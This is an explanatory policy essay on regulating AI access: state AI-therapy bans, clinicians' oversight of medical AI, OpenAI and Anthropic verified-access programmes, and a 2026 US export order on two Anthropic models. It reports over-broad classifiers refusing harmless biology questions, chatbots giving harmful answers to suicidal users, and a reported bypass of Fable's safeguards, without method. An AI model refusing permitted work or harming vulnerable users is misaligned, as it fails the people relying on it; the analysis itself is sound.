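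Because "improve" is so broad, it is unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. A user can discuss a divorce with one for hours, even if the company never advertised it as therapy. AP reported in September 2025 that, in response to the law, one therapy app, Ash, had blocked users in Illinois and another, Earkick, had stopped describing its chatbot in medical terms. A law that depends on how a company describes its product gives the company a reason to change the description without changing the product.

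### The states that followed

Nevada had passed a similar law in June 2025. It forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, according to *states crack down on ai for behavioral health care* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025). Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, bringing the total to seven in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). These laws rest largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

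Colorado enacted its law on 3 June, two months after losing to Chiles, and it took effect on 12 August. Its sponsors argued that it is dangerous for people to mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy, as they can, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*. Maine's law reserves therapy offered to the public to licensed professionals, much as Illinois's does, the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) reports. Vermont's has a useful exception, described by Digital Health Insights, for services approved by an institutional review board or privacy board, so researchers there can study AI therapy that companies may not sell. Illinois's act has no such exception, so it may block the research needed to test it, as certification did for mifepristone.

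No court appears to have ruled on any of these laws yet. They are easier to defend than Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, because they require qualifications and do not favour one view over another. But they apply to conversation because of its therapeutic purpose, so a court could still treat them as restrictions on content, which is the question Kagan left open. A company challenging one of these laws would also have to establish that its chatbot's output counts as protected speech, which is disputed.

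Strict scrutiny would require Illinois to explain why a milder measure was not enough. Utah's 2025 law is milder. It lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and limits what they do with users' data. Disclosure can help keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a therapist, but it does little for someone who knows it is a chatbot and follows its bad advice. Disclosure rules can also fail in court. In *NIFLA*, the Court also ruled against California's requirement that unlicensed centres tell clients they had no medical licence, because the state had not shown a real need for the notice and it was too burdensome.

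A New York law signed in October 2026 regulates chatbots' behaviour. It lists a dozen kinds of unsafe features that companion chatbots may not use with children, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law applies whether or not a company mentions therapy, so companies cannot avoid it by changing their marketing.

### Does AI therapy help people or harm them?

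The best-known trial of AI therapy tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built to treat mental illness. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in those with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31 percent in those with anxiety. Both groups improved more than people on the waiting list.

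The trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, and contacted participants 15 times about safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. Having a chatbot treat people directly under human supervision has some of the best evidence behind it, but Illinois forbids therapists to do this with their clients.

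Other chatbots have done worse. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested how several models and commercial therapy bots responded to messages from imaginary users who were suicidal, delusional or otherwise ill. The models answered inappropriately about a fifth of the time, and some of the therapy bots did so much more often. Human therapists answered appropriately 93 percent of the time. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, one bot gave the height of a bridge. Companies have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the study still shows that a company could sell a therapy bot with dangerous faults.

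The most serious reports concern general-purpose chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility. Levy reported that eight states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. These are allegations, and even proving them would not establish how often chatbots cause or prevent suicide. But many people are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide.

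McBain and colleagues (2025) found in a national survey that about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had used AI chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Many of them would not otherwise have seen a therapist. If a state removes purpose-built therapy apps but leaves general chatbots available, these users may move to products that nobody designed or tested for treating them. The case for the Illinois approach would be stronger if the state had evidence that people who lose an app find a human therapist.

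### Software for doctors and software for patients

Federal law makes a similar distinction for medical software. Software that diagnoses or treats disease is generally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it published in January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

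- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

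Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient fails the third condition and remains a device if it is meant to diagnose or treat. The developer may then have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective, though the agency does not enforce the rules for many low-risk products. Congress separately excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. An app that claims to treat depression is a device, while one that offers help with everyday stress may not be. Developers therefore have the same reason as in Illinois to word their claims carefully.

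To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its results, what data they used to develop and test it, and what its limits are. The exemption does not cover software used for urgent decisions, because a clinician would not have time to check its recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. In the 2026 version, it says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

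A single answer may be convenient, but it gives the clinician less to compare. The exemption removes the FDA's review on the assumption that the clinician will review the answer instead.

### Can clinicians catch the software's errors?

Professionals seem to have an advantage over patients in using medical AI. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people using other sources of their choice. Users left out important details and missed good suggestions. This supports treating software for patients more strictly than software for doctors, who know which details matter.

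But clinicians are also unreliable at catching wrong recommendations from software. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. An accurate AI model raised this by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about eleven. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly improve their accuracy. This explanation was cruder than the FDA recommends, and software that reads X-rays does not qualify for the exemption. Still, the result weakens the idea that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong.

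A trial in Pakistan tested a tool closer to the software that Congress exempted. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All of them could consult written recommendations from a language model. Doctors scored about 85 percent when all the recommendations were sound, and about 73 percent when the researchers had put errors into half of them. Experience helps only partly. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong AI ratings of mammograms, the most experienced readers rated only 46 percent correctly, compared with 82 percent when the AI was right.

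Clinicians can also reject good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4, a model now long outdated, scored 76 percent on difficult cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. The model alone scored well above both groups. Adding a human check to software that is already better than the human may worsen the result. However, a few written cases cannot show how well the software would handle a real patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

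These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in one way, because researchers planted many more errors than a good product would make. In ordinary use, a doctor who trusts accurate software will usually be right. But patients' safety then depends heavily on the software's accuracy, which the FDA does not review when a product is exempt. Long use may also weaken doctors' ability to check the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after Polish clinics introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

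Results are better when someone has designed and tested how clinicians and AI divide the work. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists using AI found 29 percent more breast cancers than the standard reading by two radiologists, with 44 percent fewer readings. In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health reversed the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who received its warnings made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The study did not show that patients recovered better.

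The evidence therefore supports giving some software to clinicians before patients, but it doesn't support exempting that software from independent testing because a clinician will supervise its use. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on therapists who review AI treatment plans, though Illinois relies on therapists to review them.

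## AI companies that verify their users

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have begun to check their customers rather than have a professional check what the AI produces. In 2026, both companies limited some of their models' riskiest abilities in computer security and biology to users who prove their identity and explain their intended use. These are mostly the companies' own rules, so a rejected applicant has no statute to challenge.

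Checking the request alone would not be enough, because honest and malicious users may ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find security flaws in a piece of code, which could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix them, or from a thief who wants to exploit them.

### Verified access for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, and a few organisations could get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added stricter tiers, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

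- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking that a repair had worked.
- A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports the weaknesses.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Passing the stricter check therefore mainly gave users fewer refusals. In return, they accepted stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. They also had to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who stole an account would gain its permissions. No tier permits stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI's announcements do not describe a way for people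 it turns away to appeal.

Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project gave about 40 organisations access to the Claude Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. It gave access to organisations that secure the most critical software, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

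A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, was for vetted security professionals. Anthropic expanded it on 6 October, as it announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
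- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing code that exploits a flaw. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests to its security measures, which for the two higher tiers include background checks on staff. A penetration-testing firm must also show evidence of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs separate approval.

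Anthropic retains participants' data by default to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It aims to decide applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days. Anthropic mentions appeals in its rules on identity checks but not in the programme's own rules.

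### Verified access for biology

OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to qualified American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In one test on unpublished data, the model's best of ten attempts beat more than 95 percent of human experts at predicting the function of RNA sequences.

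Only institutions and academic laboratories can apply for access. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person responsible for safety. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the programme's two current tiers. Discovery covers everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring than Research, the higher tier. Research covers frontier work and, for a limited set of organisations, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Approved users may not build either tier into products for outsiders. Applicants can question a decision by following the instructions in the decision notice or contacting customer support.

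Researchers can apply for the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos models through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that access goes to vetted organisations and that Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The page describes no appeal process. Approval for security work does not lift the safeguards on biology, so a company that needs access for both must apply twice.

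### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only Fable is on general sale. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, including classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, and the gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This small average gap understates the effect on someone who works entirely in a blocked area. Anthropic acknowledges that its public models block most security work.

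An AI company runs its model on computers it controls, so it can come close to selling a product that stops working when a customer tries to misuse it. A pharmacist cannot do this with cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine. The AI company also sees every request, whereas a gun dealer sees the buyer once. Monitoring might therefore catch a trusted insider whom no identity check would have stopped.

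But public users then depend on the accuracy of the classifiers, and can be wrongly refused even if they have never applied for anything. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers complained that it rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and security to an older model. Anthropic said it started with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules with expert advice. According to Park, writing for the news site Forkast, the August update cut rerouting of harmless biology questions by about 85 percent.

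### Why defenders might come first

Before these programmes began, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for this approach in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They proposed "differential access", under which AI developers would give defenders better access to powerful security tools than other people get. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Some defenders would still get access to the riskiest capabilities, because attackers may eventually obtain similar ones and defenders need time to prepare.

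The argument depends on defenders' head start having a lasting benefit. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker with an equally good model can't use that flaw, so a head start of a few months can protect people for years. If everybody gets the model on the same day, an attacker may need to find only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed yet.

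The argument is weaker in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine takes months or years to develop and produce, and some people will never receive it. Early access can still help people detect outbreaks and design treatments, and OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers of biological defences. But a head start would probably have to be much longer than with software to do as much good.

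Most evidence of defensive benefit comes from the companies and their customers. Some organisations with early access to Mythos reported finding at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). At Booz Allen, an American contractor, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days, which the firm estimated would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. OpenAI reported in April that its Codex Security tool had helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws.

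A verified flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The figures also show that the models are useful to defenders, but they don't show that restricting the models helps, since a wider release would have let more defenders search for flaws too. Judging the restriction would require an estimate of how many attacks it prevented or delayed, and neither company appears to have published one.

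### A check on a million applicants

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, since neither company appears to publish its error rates. The check blocks 90 malicious applicants and admits 10. It also turns away 49,995 honest applicants, or about 556 for every malicious one it blocks.

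The check is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than its wrongful refusals cause. If each misuser would cause harm *H* and each wrongful refusal causes harm *C*, then 90 × *H* must be greater than 49,995 × *C*. The average misuser would have to cause at least about 556 times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal.

| Harm per misuser | Cost per wrongful refusal | Harm prevented | Cost of refusals | Worth it? |
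|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $9 million | $50 million | No |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $90 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $1 million | $5,000 | $90 million | $250 million | No |
| $100 million | $5,000 | $9 billion | $250 million | Yes |

The same check could be excessive for preventing petty fraud but worthwhile for preventing an epidemic. The harm from refusing an applicant is also hard to estimate. An applicant who succeeds a week later faces only a short delay, but if the applicant maintains software that millions of people use, an unrepaired flaw could harm all of them.

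The share of misusers a check stops can also be a misleading measure of how much harm it prevents. Most malicious applicants might do little damage, while one or two could do an enormous amount. If the most capable misusers are also the best at seeming legitimate, a check that stops 90 percent of misusers would prevent much less than 90 percent of the harm.

Tiered access can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly rejected. Suppose only 10,000 of the million need the most dangerous capability, and this group includes all 100 misusers. Checking only that group, with the same error rates, still blocks 90 misusers but wrongly rejects only 495 people, or 5.5 for each misuser blocked. This is a reason to keep the strictest checks for capabilities that few honest people need, which is roughly what both companies do.

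### Choosing winners

A security firm with a better model can find flaws that its rivals miss, so a company that decides who gets the model also influences which security firms succeed. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the large security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the early participants. Elisity, which sells network security software, has already advertised its admission to Anthropic's programme, promoting itself as the first company in its specialty to announce that it had joined.

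OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own security products. Anthropic's product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has so far not let approved customers sell products that allow their own clients to give the model instructions. This rule has a good safety reason, since Anthropic has not checked those clients. But it also limits Anthropic's competitors, so it deserves some of the suspicion that Tennessee's casket law attracted.

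OpenAI replies that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promises clear, objective criteria and has given grants to smaller specialist firms such as Trail of Bits. Anthropic publishes detailed lists of acceptable evidence. These measures make favouritism harder to hide, but they are weaker than the "shall-issue" gun permits that the Supreme Court approved of in *Bruen*, because Anthropic warns applicants that meeting its criteria does not guarantee approval.

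### Small teams and foreign researchers

The evidence that makes an applicant easy to trust is often evidence that it is well established. To apply for Red Team Access, a small penetration-testing firm without accreditation or a public record must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide proof of recent work. Individuals can't apply for that tier, however talented they are. GPT-Rosalind's requirements suit a drug company with a compliance department better than a start-up with five employees.

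Researchers outside the United States have had fewer ways to get access. They waited five months longer than American companies for GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI's academic plan still covers only American universities. A foreign company may also hesitate to apply for Specialized Access if the US government will review its plans.

The companies have tried to compensate. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, although a cheaper subscription does not replace verified access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company has also launched a $35 million fund for the security of open-source software, which is free, shared code.

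A more promising answer is to give people the results of a model's work without giving them access to the model. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. A volunteer in Nairobi who maintains a project can learn about its flaws without passing a check designed for companies. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to develop a new method, but it is a less restrictive alternative for the many people who mainly need their software repaired.

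### Models that anyone can download

Verified access works only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without an identity check or monitoring, and nobody can withdraw the copies. When OpenAI launched its security programme, it predicted that many models with strong security abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

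If misusers can get an equally good open-weight model, refusing them access to a commercial one prevents little harm. In the example of a million applicants, suppose half of the 90 blocked misusers do the same harm with a downloaded model. The check then prevents half as much harm, and to justify it, the average misuser has to do about 1,111 times as much harm as refusing an honest applicant does. Honest applicants who are refused also lose less if they can download a substitute, but a defender who settles for a weaker model may miss flaws.

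Biological tools present the same problem. Many are specialised models trained on DNA or proteins, and scientists often release them freely. According to Park, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August 2026 that their Evo models could design working virus genomes. Evo 2 is open-weight, so its developers could not rely on verifying users. They excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, which limits what it can do for everyone, including scientists with good reasons to study those viruses. Screening of synthetic DNA orders adds a later check, whichever model someone used for the design.

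The best reply is that restricting access can be worthwhile even if it only delays misuse. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best commercial ones by months, and defenders can repair flaws during that period. The benefit is therefore temporary. Mississippi's prescription rule for cold medicine was still in force after Mexican methamphetamine had replaced the home-made kind, which removed most of the rule's usefulness. An AI company should relax its checks on a capability once similar models are freely available, unless its own model still gives misusers a substantial advantage.

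### Why constitutional tests do not bind the companies

The American Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a researcher whom Anthropic rejects can't demand that the company show a compelling interest or a narrowly tailored rule, as New York had to in *Carey*. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run its public-access television channels, and the non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held that the First Amendment did not apply to the non-profit, because running the channels was not a traditional and exclusive function of government.

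The Constitution can apply to a private decision if the government compels it or takes part closely enough to share responsibility. When Anthropic consults officials about Specialized Access and then decides for itself, a refusal is probably still a private decision. If the officials effectively decided, the applicant could argue that the government had refused access. A list of users that required government approval would directly raise the question of who decided. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

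European law is slightly stricter with private gatekeepers. In *Fra.bo* (2012), the European Court of Justice applied the rules on free movement of goods to a private German body that certified plumbing parts, because German law treated certified parts as compliant and most customers would not buy uncertified ones. A private gatekeeper may therefore have to meet the standards that apply to public bodies if the law makes its approval almost indispensable, which is not the case for OpenAI or Anthropic today.

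Several ordinary laws do apply to private companies:

- Competition law generally lets a company choose its own customers, but a monopolist has less freedom. In the European Union, a dominant company may have to supply something that its rivals cannot do without. Agreements between companies are riskier. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably warn each other about proven misuse, but an agreement to reject the same security firms could amount to an illegal boycott.
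- Contract law protects approved customers more than applicants, and the contracts favour the company. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to approved uses and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend them without a refund if it thinks safety or its business requires it. American courts usually expect parties to exercise such discretion in good faith, but they are reluctant to override clear terms.
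- Discrimination law forbids some reasons for refusal. A federal statute from 1866 bars racial discrimination in making contracts, though appeals courts disagree about whether it stops private companies from rejecting people because they are not citizens. California, where both companies have their headquarters, forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin, citizenship or immigration status, but that law protects people within the state. A researcher abroad whom a company rejects over nationality would have to rely mainly on local law.

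European data protection law comes closest to providing an appeal. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can often ask for human review. An independent researcher whose living depends on access could plausibly claim that right after an automated refusal.

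## The US order restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026

An AI company can usually turn a customer away without meeting any constitutional test. But in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restrictions lasted 18 days. No court ruled on them, and it is still unclear whether export law allowed them.

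### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. Officials and developers would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit covers only the powers created by that section, and a later clause preserves any powers that other laws already give officials.

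Anthropic released the two models a week later, on 9 June. As with the later versions, only Fable went on general sale. Mythos went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic needed "an individually-validated license" before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Spencer Fane, the law firm that later challenged the order for one of Anthropic's customers, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

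The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Unlike a gun dealer, who can ask for identification at the counter, Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people without collecting proof of citizenship. The shutdown also cut off allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

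On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he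 did not define what would count as a change or a breach.

### The two powers the government claimed

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it did not have to. They also asked whether models that remained on sale had the same abilities as the restricted ones.

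Lutnick's other authority was a rule on military intelligence. The department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It can do so by private letter, without publishing a rule first, and had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. But the rule concerns particular users in particular countries, whereas the letter covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including a Canadian programmer writing software for lawyers.

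The department could reply that only a worldwide rule would work, because a Russian intelligence officer can easily pose as a Canadian online. That worry is reasonable for a service that does not check nationality. But the same argument would justify extending almost any rule about a few countries to the whole world, and the list of countries would mean very little.

### Is using a model an export?

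Both provisions also depend on what export law covers, which is "technology", defined as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify the other items. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.

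Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the claim of authority plausible but thought it depended on what exactly the government meant to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three possibilities:

- **The weights.** They fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix a faulty safeguard.
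- **The answers.** Working attack code might count as information necessary to use a controlled item, and the customer does receive it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular kinds of answer.
- **All use of the model.** Lutnick's letter restricted this, and it is the hardest to fit into export law.

Under the rules, "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a conversation with Fable does not release technology, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also treated remote use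 of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The department's best response is probably to point to distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A user who collects enough answers can copy some of the stronger model's abilities, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. The essay replies that the rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison is fair but not decisive, because distillation works well enough to worry AI companies constantly, while reconstructing source code is slow and inefficient.

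Critics of the order also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending in June. The bill would let the department regulate remote use of controlled items, so they inferred that the department did not already have that power. That inference is weak, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot change what a 2018 law means. The advisory opinions are better evidence, because they show how the department had understood the law and because companies had relied on them for years.

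### Why Legion LegalTech's lawsuit ended without a ruling

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, but complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform around Fable, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

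Legion claimed that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", like books and films, which Congress has exempted from those emergency powers. This argument might have helped Legion less than it seems to, because Lutnick had relied on export law, which has no identical exemption.

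The claim that Lutnick had exceeded the 2018 Act was more promising. Congress exempted most decisions under that Act from arbitrary-and-capricious review, so a challenger generally cannot win by showing that the department ignored evidence or reversed its policy without explanation. The challengers in the mifepristone cases relied heavily on such arguments. Someone challenging an export order has to show that the department had no power to issue it or that the order violated the Constitution.

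The court never decided whether Legion was right. Anthropic restored access on 1 July and Legion dropped the case, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). There was no longer an order to set aside, but Legion could have tried to continue. American courts sometimes decide a case after the government backs down if it remains free to do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. But with its access restored, Legion had little to gain from paying for a precedent. Anthropic, like the laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, had even more to lose by suing a government whose cooperation it needed.

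### Judging a security claim

The FDA's reasons for restricting mifepristone and most of the studies were public, so clinics could point out what the agency had overlooked. Judges usually defer more to security officials, because they may be relying on secret intelligence to predict what an enemy will do and may have to act before anyone is hurt. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China could exploit Americans' data, without requiring proof that it had already done so.

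This resembles the precaution that European judges allowed in the pharmacy cases. It makes sense for questions about a foreign government's intentions, but less for questions that outsiders can test, such as whether Fable gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic tested this and reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, restricting Fable prevented very little, because those models stayed on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter.

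The administration saw the matter differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw Fable. By his account, the order was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A court applying the European consistency requirement would have asked why similar models were not restricted, but an American court reviewing an export order might never raise that question.

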